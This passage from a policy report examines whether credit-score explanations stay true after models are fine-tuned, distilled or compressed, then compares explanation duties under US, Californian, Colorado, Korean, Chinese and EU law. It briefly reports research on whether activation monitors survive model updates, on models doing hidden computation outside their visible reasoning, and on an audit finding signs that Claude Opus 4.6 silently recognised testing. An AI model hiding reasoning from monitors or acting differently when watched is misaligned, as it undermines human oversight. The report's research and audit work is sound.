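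Adding a reward for agreement between reasoning and answer restored the consistency. But when Zhao and colleagues combined this reward with training examples that contained misleading text, training became unstable and the models risked learning shortcuts. Their measure is also weaker than the tests on Llama, because reasoning can end in the same answer the model gives without having caused it. A reward for agreement could encourage such reasoning.

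Fine-tuning can also improve faithfulness directly. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters write several chains of reasoning for each question. They scored each chain on one measure of faithfulness, trained each model towards the best-scoring chains, and checked whether it also improved on other measures.

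Four of the six measures altered the written reasoning, and a fifth compared the inputs that mattered to the answer with those that mattered to the reasoning. The sixth, a weight-based measure, removed the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights and checked whether the answer changed. Training on the weight-based measure improved the other five in 24 of 30 comparisons on the first dataset and 23 of 25 on the second. Training on one of the altered-text measures improved the other three less reliably, in 45 of 72 comparisons on the first dataset and 51 of 72 on the second.

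Most of these results are encouraging, but the gains could be small. Training a model so that its answers depended more on its reasoning than on filler raised the weight-based measure by only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A supplier that reports an improvement on one measure may have made little difference to the others. The lender should ask which measure the supplier trained on and request results on a different one.

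In a common training procedure, a firm generates solutions, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. It checks only the answer, so it also keeps correct answers that came with irrelevant reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) offers a possible improvement by adding a penalty when a reasoning step depends on earlier text that the logical structure of the argument does not support.

### Fine-tuning and tools that read activations

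Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran the most systematic of these tests on probes. Duan trained the probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then kept the probes fixed and updated the models in twelve ways, five using quantisation and seven using fine-tuning. Repeating this at six depths in the network, with five probes each, gave 2,520 usable tests.

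Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Duan counted a drop of at least 0.05 as large and treated any probe that fell below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Tests with a big drop | Tests with an unusable probe |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, depending on the method | 0.8–3.3% | None of 840 |
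| Fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation | 43% | 14% |
| The same, on a model already quantised to 4 bits | 54% | 14% |

These averages combine probes with very different results. Across all updates, 57% of tests on the personal-data probes showed a big drop, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. A lender that relied on a probe to detect health information in free-text boxes should therefore test that probe separately. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports uneven losses. Standard probes on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost roughly 8 to 10 percentage points of AUC after refusal training, but quantisation alone caused no comparable loss.

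The information that the probes were trained to detect had usually survived. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal to where the old probes could not detect it. Duan also repaired old probes without labelled data by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. In a smaller set of 216 tests, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it.

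Duan counted recovering half of the lost performance as a repair, which is a generous standard. But the personal-data probes returned almost exactly to their original performance. The method needs the old model to produce the matching activations, which is another reason for a supplier to keep that model.

The evidence on sparse autoencoders is more mixed. An autoencoder trained before fine-tuning might still work afterward, partly because fine-tuning often reuses mechanisms that a model already has. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an autoencoder trained on a base model to study fine-tuned versions, and cited earlier evidence that such autoencoders transfer well to models trained to follow instructions.

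*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested autoencoders on models that had some of their weights removed. On the original Gemma 3 1B, the autoencoder failed to reproduce 1.1% of the variation in the activations. Careful pruning of half the weights raised this to only 2.4%. Deleting the smallest half of the weights instead raised it to 7.7%, and the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoder failed to reproduce 26.7% of the variation before any pruning, so its explanations were already incomplete.

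Low reconstruction error does not guarantee a useful tool. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the autoencoders for fine-tuned models had much lower error than those for the base model, but the base model's autoencoders were far better for detecting AI-written text. A firm should test the tool on the task it will be used for, such as identifying what lowered a credit score.

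A newer kind of tool translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model they want to study to describe an activation in words, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic used the tool to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found signs that the model recognised when it was being tested without saying so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions. Because both copies start from one version of the model, a firm that fine-tunes that model should check the descriptions again before relying on them.

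### Distilled students and their teachers' reasons

*Distilled Circuits* (2025) cites evidence that a distilled student model can match its teacher's predictions through different internal mechanisms, and that students tend to pick up simple but misleading patterns. For example, a teacher might weigh an applicant's rent against income, while the student learns that applicants from certain postcodes are usually refused. The two models would agree until someone with a low rent applied from one of those postcodes.

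Some of a teacher's behaviour does carry over to its student. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter student on the written reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter teacher, then measured whether both models concentrated on the same sentences. All four agreement scores rose by between 0.04 and 0.08 after distillation, but the highest was already 0.70 beforehand, so much of the agreement did not come from distillation. Two models can also concentrate on the same sentence and draw different conclusions from it.

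*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a clearer example of an ability that did not transfer. Claude Opus 4.5 does better on some arithmetic problems if it first writes meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, because it does useful computation internally while writing. Researchers trained Qwen3-235B on those outputs. It learned to write the filler and became better at arithmetic, but the filler gave it no additional benefit because it had copied the visible text without the hidden computation.

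Firms can also try to transfer the mechanism. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a training objective that aligns selected internal parts of the student with those of the teacher, and reports that these students outperformed ones trained on outputs alone. The method requires knowing which parts of the teacher matter for the task. The software firm could try it because it has both models, but the lender could only ask whether the firm had done so.

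These experiments show that agreement on outcomes is weak evidence of agreement on reasons. None of them used a student model that returned only loan probabilities, so they cannot provide an expected rate of disagreement for the loan product.

### Compression and input scores

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues compared six models of 7 to 72 billion parameters with quantised versions of the same models (*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, 2026). Each model explained its answers in words and suggested edits to the input that would change those answers. Quantisation typically reduced the explanations' faithfulness slightly, by up to 3.9%, and the larger models preserved it better. The drop was larger in ratings by 48 people, who scored a sample of the explanations up to 8.5% lower for trustworthiness and coherence.

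One of the tests used Shapley values to score how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the written explanation, then measured how closely the two sets of scores matched. This shows whether a model's explanation relies on the same inputs as its answer, but not how far the input scores have moved since compression. If quantisation shifted both the answer and the explanation from relying on card debt to relying on time in the job, the two sets of scores could still match perfectly. To find out whether the reasons have changed, a lender must calculate the input scores for the model before and after compression and compare them.

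The suggested edits were often wrong even before compression. When the full-precision Qwen2.5-7B classified news articles, only 35.4% of the edits it suggested changed its answer. The figure for the quantised versions ranged from 31.2% to 42.0%, so some did better than the original. Checking a model's account of what would change its decision therefore requires making the change and running the model again.

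### Retraining and advice to applicants

Wang and colleagues tested each model on edits that the same model had suggested. A lender, by contrast, gives an applicant advice based on one version of its model and may assess the next application with another. How often the advice then fails depends on how much retraining changes the scores and how far above the cut-off the advice would have put the applicant. A failure rate measured on one product is therefore weak evidence of the rate on another.

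Advice with a larger margin above the cut-off is more likely to survive retraining. Suppose retraining leaves the average score unchanged but shifts individual scores by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 3 points. Advice that would have brought an applicant exactly to the cut-off of 60 fails half the time. Advice aimed at 61, as in the lender's draft letter about €2,000 of debt, fails 37% of the time, compared with 16% for advice aimed at 63 and 5% for advice aimed at 65. If retraining also lowered every score by one point, the advice aimed at 61 would fail half the time.

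Counterfactual methods look for the smallest sufficient change, so they tend to leave little margin. The lender could recommend a larger change to be safer, but the applicant would then have to reduce their debt further. If cutting debt by €2,000 adds 7 points, reaching 65 instead of 61 would take a cut of about €3,100. The lender could give both figures and explain that the smaller one applies only to the version of the model that made the decision.

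### A test procedure

The lender and its suppliers can use the same procedure for fine-tuning, distillation, compression and routine retraining:

1. Freeze the old version, including its input template, cut-off and explanation method, and record what is about to change.
2. Agree how much change is acceptable before anyone sees the results.
3. Run both versions on exactly the same applications.
4. Compare the decisions.
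5. Compare the main reasons, and check separately that each version's reasons are true of that version.
6. Apply the old version's advice to refused applications and submit the altered applications to the new version.

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) provides a useful vocabulary for the record of the change. It classifies 48 techniques by what changes, why, with what data, for how long, how much of the model is affected and what type of model it is. They include editing a single fact in a model and changing the documents it retrieves, neither of which needs much computing. The lender should run the procedure after changes like these too.

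Setting limits before a test prevents a firm from deciding afterwards that whatever happened was acceptable. Duan defined a big drop and an unusable probe before the full experiment, then checked whether the conclusion depended on the exact threshold for a big drop. With thresholds from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantisation and above 35% for fine-tuning.

The lender also needs to know how much the explanations vary when nothing has changed. Some explanation methods use random samples, so running the same method twice on the old version can produce different main reasons. A difference between the old and new versions is evidence about the new model only if it exceeds this variation.

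The applications should include enough unusual cases. If only 40 of 1,000 applicants are self-employed and 30% of them get new reasons, the margin of error on the 30% is about 14 percentage points. The lender should add more self-employed applicants to the test and report their results separately.

### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. The software firm replaces its student model with a newly distilled one, and the lender runs both versions on 1,000 past applications. The product lists the two factors that most affected each score, and the lender counts the main reasons as changed if either factor is missing from the new version's list.

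| Comparison | Result | Limit agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Different outcome | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 5% |
| Same outcome, different main reasons | 264 of 880 (30%) | 10% |
| Refused again after following the old advice | 46 of 200 (23%) | 10% |

The old version refused 400 applicants and the new one refuses 410, so the refusal rate has hardly changed. But the new version refuses 65 people whom the old one approved, and approves 55 whom the old one refused. The other 880 outcomes are the same, so the versions usually agree on these applications, though they may reach their decisions in different ways. Checking whether either version is right would require knowing who repaid.

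The reasons changed in 264 of the 880 cases (30%), so a letter based on the old version would often misdescribe a decision by the new one. Chance is an unlikely cause, because the margin of error is about 3 percentage points and running the old version twice on the same cases changed the reasons in only 44 (5%). The problem is worse for people who receive refusal letters, since the reasons changed for 138 of the 345 applicants whom both versions refused (40%).

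The new explanations could be true despite the 30%, because the new model may really weigh applicants' finances differently, in which case its explanations should change. To find out, the lender takes 500 applications, replaces one named factor at a time with a typical value and checks whether the score moves as the explanation implies. The old version passes on 460 (92%) and the new one on 450 (90%), a difference small enough to be chance. The explanations therefore still work about as well as before, and the change is mainly in the model's reasons. If the new version had passed on only 305, the problem would have been in the explanation feature.

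Some of the 264 changes may also be trivial. If the second and third factors differ by a tenth of a point, a tiny shift can swap them. The lender should count such near-ties separately, using a definition it chose before the test.

For the advice test, the lender picks 200 refused applicants, edits each application as the old version advised and confirms that the old version would then approve all of them. The new version refuses 46 of the edited applications (23%). The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 17% and 29%, well above the limit. The rate is about half as high for applicants whom the old version approved without edits, of whom the new version refuses 65 out of 600 (11%). A higher rate is expected when advice brings people only just above the cut-off.

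The original letters correctly described what would have changed the old decision, but given the 23%, the lender should not let people treat them as a promise about the next application. The lender could delay the update, or assess returning applicants with the old version for a few months. The 23% does not predict how many real applicants would fail, because some will not follow the advice, and others will use their savings to repay the debt or change jobs in the meantime.

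### Who can run each test

The lender can run the most useful comparisons without seeing the model's weights if its supplier offers both versions and allows enough queries. Exact Shapley values for 10 inputs need 1,024 model runs per application, so comparing two versions on 1,000 applications takes about 2 million runs. Replacing one input at a time needs only 11 runs per application, or 22,000 in total, but can miss effects that depend on two inputs together.

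| Test | Access needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare decisions and old advice | Both versions, with the same inputs and cut-off | Software firm; reseller or lender if the old version is still available |
| Compare input scores | The same, plus unrounded scores and many queries | Software firm; reseller or lender if query limits allow |
| Cut short or alter written reasoning | Control over the text from which the model continues | Software firm; others only if the product allows it |
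| Test probes and autoencoders | Activations from both versions | Software firm; anyone else who holds both sets of weights |
| Compare a student with its teacher | Both models | Software firm |

The developer of the original model can't run any of these tests on the loan product unless someone gives it the later versions. The applicant has even less access and can only apply again, which provides a comparison for only one case and may be recorded on their credit file.

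The software firm can run every test, but it also has a product to sell. An independent auditor could use the firm's access and choose the applications without telling the firm in advance. When comparing the student and teacher, the auditor would look especially for applications where both models give the same outcome but respond differently when one input changes. Nobody can make that comparison if the firm has deleted the teacher.

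## How rules outside the EU assign the duty

Under EU law, the software firm, the reseller and the lender will eventually share the work of explaining a credit score. Lawmakers elsewhere have mostly given the duty to one firm. US credit law and Chinese data protection law put it on the firm that makes the decision. One Californian law binds whoever changes a model, and another requires the original provider to act against licensees who break the rules. South Korea has proposed letting a firm rely on its supplier's compliance.

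### US credit law: the lender alone

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give people specific reasons for refusing them credit. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a lender to tell the applicant the outcome within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refusal notice must state the reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. A lender cannot meet the requirement by saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

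The lender has the same duty whether it built its model or bought it. The software firm and the reseller do not have to give the applicant reasons, and they owe the lender only what their contracts promise.

Regulation B's official commentary specifies the reasons a lender must give more exactly than the AI Act does. The reasons must relate to factors the system scored, and the lender cannot leave out a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

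The commentary also accepts two methods for picking the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, taken either from people who scored at or just above the pass mark or from all applicants. The two methods can produce different main reasons, and either result complies. Suppose the applicant gets 8 points for card debt and 5 for time in the job. If people at or just above the pass mark average 15 and 9, the shortfalls are 7 and 4, so debt is the main reason. If all applicants average 12 and 11, the shortfalls are 4 and 6, so time in the job is the main reason.

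These methods suit a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The 1-billion-parameter student model in the loan product has no separate points for debt or employment. The commentary allows other methods that give substantially similar results, so a lender could probably use Shapley values measured against one of the same two groups. The lender would still have to choose which group to use, and that choice could change the reasons listed in the letter.

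### What remains of the federal guidance

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) concluded that a lender cannot use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In the other circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders using AI cannot tick reasons on its sample forms that do not accurately describe why they refused someone. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

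The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page includes the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one.

The act, Regulation B and the official commentary remain. The circulars had interpreted those rules without adding to them, so a lender still owes specific reasons and still has no exemption for opaque models. But the agency has withdrawn its plainest statement of that position and may no longer want to enforce it. Applicants can sue under the act themselves. The National Consumer Law Center, a non-profit that supports consumers' lawyers, has published advice on using the withdrawn documents in court and considers many of them very useful in litigation (NCLC, 2025). A judge may find their reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it.

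### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the replacement, SB 26-189, sets transparency and documentation duties and gives consumers rights when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about them. A tool can materially influence a decision that a person makes, so human review alone should not exempt a firm from the Colorado law, although it can exempt one from Article 22 of the GDPR.

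Colorado's new AI law applies to both developers and deployers, but requires less of them than the 2024 law it replaced. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers dropped the duty to conduct impact assessments. The 2024 law treated anyone who intentionally and substantially modified an AI system as its developer. A firm that fine-tunes models for sale may need to check whether the new definition includes it.

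SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Colorado's attorney general has until that day to adopt the required rules clarifying the disclosures, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026), so firms may have little time to adjust their notices.

### California: whoever changes the model

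California's AB 2013, which has required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data since 1 January 2026, is unusually clear about modified models. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces or "substantially modifies" an AI system for public use. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what a generative system does or how well it performs, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning".

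The developer must post a summary of the data on its website before releasing the system or the modification to Californians. The summary must cover twelve points, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, when the data was collected, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

Under California's law, a modifier documents only the data it used itself, as it would under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. But under the guidelines, whether the duty applies depends mainly on how much compute the modifier used, whereas in California it depends on how the modification affects the system. A company that lightly fine-tunes a chatbot to give debt advice would not have to provide a data summary under the guidelines, but it would in California if the fine-tuning materially changed the chatbot. California's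 law does not define "materially", so the company makes the initial judgement itself.

The duty is easier to assign after distillation here than in the EU. Whoever trains a student model is a developer because they have produced a system, even if distillation does not count as modifying the teacher. If the developer trained the student on text generated by the teacher, it would probably have to disclose that it used synthetic data. It might not have to name the teacher, because it could argue that it generated the dataset and is therefore the source.

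AB 2013 does not cover the loan product, which generates nothing for the public. Even if it did, a data summary would not tell a refused applicant much. Conventus Law points out that the act also contains no compliance mechanism and doesn't define the "high-level" summary it requires. Anyone enforcing it would probably have to use California's general unfair competition law.

### California: policing by licence

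The California AI Transparency Act requires AI-generated images, video and audio to carry hidden marks that identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. The act does not require marks in text, including credit scores, but it is one of the few laws that make one firm respond to another firm's changes.

Many guides describe a version that no longer applies. Under the old text in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, a provider had to bind its licensees by contract to keep the marking capability. If it learned that a licensee had disabled the marks, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. SB 1000 replaced this rule on 30 September 2026, less than two months after the act took effect. The text published by CalMatters (2026) sets out a longer process:

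1. When it grants a licence, the provider tells the licensee about its duties under the act.
2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report which it did.
4. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it did neither, the provider informs the state's attorney general.

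A system could therefore produce unmarked images for seven days after the provider found out. It could do so for much longer if the provider never found out, because SB 1000 expressly does not require providers to monitor their licensees. The word "identifiable" also leaves out people who download open weights anonymously.

The new process solves a problem for developers of open models. The Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, so a developer who had used it would have struggled to revoke it within 96 hours. That developer can now send a notice instead.

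The law leaves a gap if the provider ends the authorisation without a notice, because the 96-hour deadline and the report to the attorney general both depend on one. SB 1000 also removed the old requirement that licensees stop using a system after revocation, so the provider might have to sue a licensee that kept using the system.

SB 1000 also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A small firm that modifies an image generator and offers it to Californians may now be a provider itself, with its own duty to mark. A firm that distils a new generator may also be a provider, even if the result is not a "modified version" of the original.

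The licence rule matters most for modified systems that the public can't use. In California, an advertising agency that disables the marks on a licensed generator for its own work must repair the generator or stop using it once it receives a notice. EU law may not require the agency to do either. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for a provider, so ignoring a known breach for 30 days could cost a provider $150,000.

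### South Korea: relying on the developer

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 34 requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI to plan how they will explain, as far as technically possible, the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), from the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, gives loan screening as an example of high-impact AI. These businesses must publish the key elements of the plan, except trade secrets, and keep records of their safety measures for five years.

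The Korean duty applies only "as far as technically possible", so it is weaker than the one the CJEU set out in Dun & Bradstreet, which complexity does not excuse. If nobody can explain a distilled model well, a Korean supplier can at least argue that its plan goes as far as technology allows.

South Korea's AI Basic Act binds firms that develop and supply AI, and firms that offer products or services using a developer's AI. According to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the act gives little detail on which firm in the supply chain owes which duty. The science ministry supplied some of that detail in a decree. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* (2025) describes the September 2025 draft, which would treat a firm as having met its duties for high-impact AI if the developer had met them and the firm had not substantially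 changed the system's functions. A firm should check the final decree before relying on this provision.

The rule would save a reseller from repeating work the software firm had already done. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objects in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the rule exempts most businesses that use AI without building it.

A test based on functions also works badly for explanations. Suppose the reseller replaces the loan model with a smaller student model that gives nearly the same scores. The product still scores loans, so the reseller could argue that its functions are unchanged and keep relying on the software firm's explanation plan, even though that plan describes a model the product no longer contains. The AI Act's test is better here because a loss of interpretability can count as a substantial modification.

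Some in the industry wanted a rule closer to the EU's. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a US trade group, asked in its comments on the decree that a firm be treated as the developer if it substantially modifies a general-purpose system for a high-impact use the original developer had not intended. CCIA (2025) argued that whoever controls the final application should be responsible for it. The proposal would also relieve the association's larger members of responsibility for what their customers do, but the argument about control is sound.

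Lawmakers designed the act to protect people affected by AI decisions. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, criticises the ministry's rules for shifting that protection towards "users", who include businesses that buy AI from a supplier. Developers must therefore protect sophisticated customers who often control how the system operates.

Korea may soon change this. Park reports that a presidential council has called for amendments, and the software industry group BSA (2026) said in August that the act was being revised. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. After that it can order a firm to correct breaches of the high-impact duties. Some other breaches, including failure to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact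 or generative AI, carry fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

### China: naming the model

China regulates AI through separate measures on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative services and labelling. Park thinks a single general law is unlikely. Firms that offer certain generative services to the public must register them with the authorities. In an April 2024 notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China told firms whose products use a registered model to display the model's name and registration number prominently or on the product's details page.

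This duty is small, but it lets buyers know which model a product is built on, which Cursor's customers had to learn from an outsider. It works best when a product calls someone else's model unchanged. If a firm has trained the model further, the original name gives only part of the lineage. The duty would not cover a distilled student, because it does not call its teacher, or the loan scorer, because it is not a generative service for the public.

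Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is more useful for individual decisions. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights or interests, that person can demand an explanation from the organisation handling their data and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. As in US credit law, the firm that bought the model must explain the decision, and the article gives it no right to demand an explanation from its supplier.

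### The same change under each design

The designs differ most when a supplier quietly replaces a model. Suppose a firm replaces a product's model with a distilled student, and the scores barely change, but the main reasons for them change for 30% of people. The table applies each design to this case, assuming that it covers the product.

| Design | What happens after the swap |
|---|---|
| Duty on the user alone (US credit law, China's Article 24) | The lender's next letters may be wrong, and it answers for them even if it never heard of the swap |
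| Duty on the modifier (AB 2013) | The supplier publishes new information if the change is material, but can point to the matching scores and argue that it is not |
| Reliance on the supplier (Korea's draft decree) | A reseller that made the swap may still rely on the developer's work on the old model |
| Policing by licence (SB 1000) | Nothing, until the original provider happens to learn that the product breaks the rules |

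When the duty falls on the user, an applicant always knows whom to ask. Putting it on the modifier gives the work to the party that knows about the change from the start, but AB 2013 imposes that duty only for training data.

Reliance and licensing both save effort, since one firm's compliance can serve many others and nobody has to inspect every customer. They work best for duties that a firm can check quickly, such as the duty to mark an image. Checking whether a reason is true of a particular model takes hundreds of test applications, and a provider that doesn't monitor its licensees won't run those tests.

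### The loan refusal in the United States and South Korea

If the four firms in the loan chain operated in the United States, the applicant would usually get reasons for the decision sooner and with less effort, because the lender would have to send or offer them within 30 days of the complete application. In the EU, the applicant generally has to ask for them.

The required content also differs. Regulation B requires only one sentence of the EU lender's draft letter, the one about card debt and a short time in the job. The lender would not have to reveal the cut-off, describe the loan officer's role or calculate what would have changed the result. Replacing that sentence with a counterfactual, which the CJEU thought might be enough, would be risky because the lender cannot leave out a principal reason. "With $2,000 less card debt, we would have approved the loan" can be true even if the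 applicant's short time in the job did more to lower the score.

A US lender is therefore at greater risk if a new version of the model changes the reasons. Regulation B excuses a mechanical, electronic or clerical error if the lender had reasonable procedures to avoid it. A lender that installed the new version without testing its explanations would struggle to use that excuse.

In South Korea, the software firm would be a developer. The reseller would be a business offering a product built on the developer's AI, and could perhaps rely on the software firm's compliance if it changed only the product's name. The lender's position is less certain. If it counts as offering a loan-screening service, it needs its own explanation plan. If it merely receives the product, it is a "user" with no duties under the Korean act, and the explanation plan exists for its benefit. Park's account of the ministry's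 rules makes this second reading plausible. The applicant would then be outside the relationship between supplier and user, whereas Article 86 of the EU's AI Act makes the lender answer directly to the applicant.

The Korean applicant would do better with an older law, the Credit Information Act. Article 36-2 lets people ask credit agencies and many lenders whether they used an automated assessment, what the result was, and which main criteria and data produced it. The applicant can then submit information in their favour, or ask for a new calculation if the data was wrong. The lender would still have to get the criteria from the software firm, and may find them in the explanation plan that the AI Basic Act requires.

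## Who bears the consequences when nobody can explain

In the EU, a refused applicant turns to the lender, whichever firm caused the problem. Whether another firm in the loan chain also pays depends on what went wrong, when the product reached the market and what the contracts promise. Three invented failures lead to quite different results:

- Wrong reasons: in early 2027 the software firm fine-tunes the student model on recent repayment data. The scores become more accurate, but the explanation feature starts naming the wrong factor. The lender tells an applicant that a short time in the job lowered the score most, when card debt did.
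- Language penalty: the developer's original model rates people lower if their writing contains mistakes typical of second-language speakers. The fine-tuned teacher still does this, and the student learns it from the teacher's probabilities. No firm tested for it, so no document mentions it.
- Withheld documents: the software firm gives the reseller its test results and a guide to interpreting the scores. The reseller calls them confidential and gives the lender neither.

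### What the lender faces

The closest precedent is from Hamburg, where the data protection authority (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000 over automated credit card refusals, according to the authority's announcement *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company's software had refused cards to several customers with good credit ratings, and the company did not properly answer them when they asked why. The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company had cooperated and worked to improve its process.

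Berlin's data protection authority had already fined a bank €300,000 for much the same thing. The bank would not give a customer comprehensible reasons for an automated refusal, according to *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*, on the city's website. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, names the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank and dates the fine to May 2023. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for such breaches, whichever is higher, so both fines were far below the maximum.

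In both cases the customers knew they had not received a proper answer. Wrong reasons are harder to detect, because the applicant gets a clear letter but cannot check it. The lender may also have a defence. The CJEU held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that an authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach. A lender that tested the explanations after every update could argue that it took proper care. That argument would be harder to make for a lender that did not object when the documents were withheld.

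The authority cannot fine the software firm or the reseller under the GDPR if neither handles the applicant's data.

Fines go to the state, so an applicant who wants money has to sue. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial or emotional harm caused by a breach, unless the controller proves that it was in no way responsible. The main difficulty is showing that a poor explanation caused the harm, since it did not cause the refusal and a good explanation would not have reversed it.

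The applicant who was given the wrong reasons has the best claim. If they were told they hadn't been in their job long enough, they might wait a year to reapply when repaying €2,000 of card debt would have been enough. If they borrowed €6,000 elsewhere during that year at 12% interest instead of the lender's 8%, the mistake cost them up to €240. Few people would go to court over that amount, though a consumer organisation could combine many such claims.

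The language penalty could lead to a discrimination claim. Directive 2000/43/EC bans ethnic discrimination in services offered to the public, including practices that look neutral but put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. Once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to prove there was none. In *Meister* (2012), a case about a job application, the CJEU held that a refusal to give any information can be one of those facts. A lender that cannot explain its scores could therefore lose partly for that reason. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), a case about a car loan, the court required a disadvantage to a particular ethnic group, so the claim could fail because second-language speakers belong to many ethnic groups.

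### AI Act fines for the other firms

From 2 December 2027, national authorities can fine firms further up the chain under the AI Act for failures in high-risk credit scoring. The maximum for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended this lower maximum to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. A reseller with 600 staff and a turnover of €80 million now risks at most €2.4 million instead of €15 million.

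The same amendment introduced fines for breaching Article 25(2), on helping a firm that takes over as provider, and Article 25(4), on written agreements with suppliers. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, but authorities cannot impose these fines until Article 25 applies. For credit scoring, it applies from 2 December 2027.

The new fines do not apply to withholding documents from the lender, because both paragraphs protect providers and the lender is a deployer. An authority would have to rely on other rules. If the reseller is the provider of a version launched in 2028, it breaches Article 13 by withholding the instructions for use. If it is only a distributor, it must check that the instructions come with the product. Breaching either duty carries the same maximum fine, but neither rule clearly entitles the lender to the software firm's full test results.

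Under Article 25(4), an authority could also fine the firm that needs the information, such as a software firm that builds a high-risk product on downloaded weights after the developer refused to sign an agreement. Some suppliers may not face fines at all, because the fine applies to "providers and operators" and the Act's definition of an operator does not cover a company that only sells training data.

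The Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 86, the right to an explanation. Each member state must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so a lender that refuses to explain may face a fine in one country and a warning in another.

The AI Office can fine a breach of any applicable rule when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model inside it. For example, if an AI company builds a recruiting system on its own model and uses it to reject job applicants, the AI Office could fine the company for failing to give the explanation Article 86 requires, once the high-risk rules apply. It has no such power over the loan chain, because different firms made the model and the product.

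Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to give the loan applicant a ruling. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts only complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises, so the applicant cannot use it. An equality body can also request a system's documentation through the national authority, but it would find nothing about the language penalty, because no firm recorded it.

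The current loan product is exempt from most of these rules unless its design changes significantly on or after 2 December 2027. The software firm could therefore damage the explanations just before that date and keep the exemption.

### The Commission's powers over model developers

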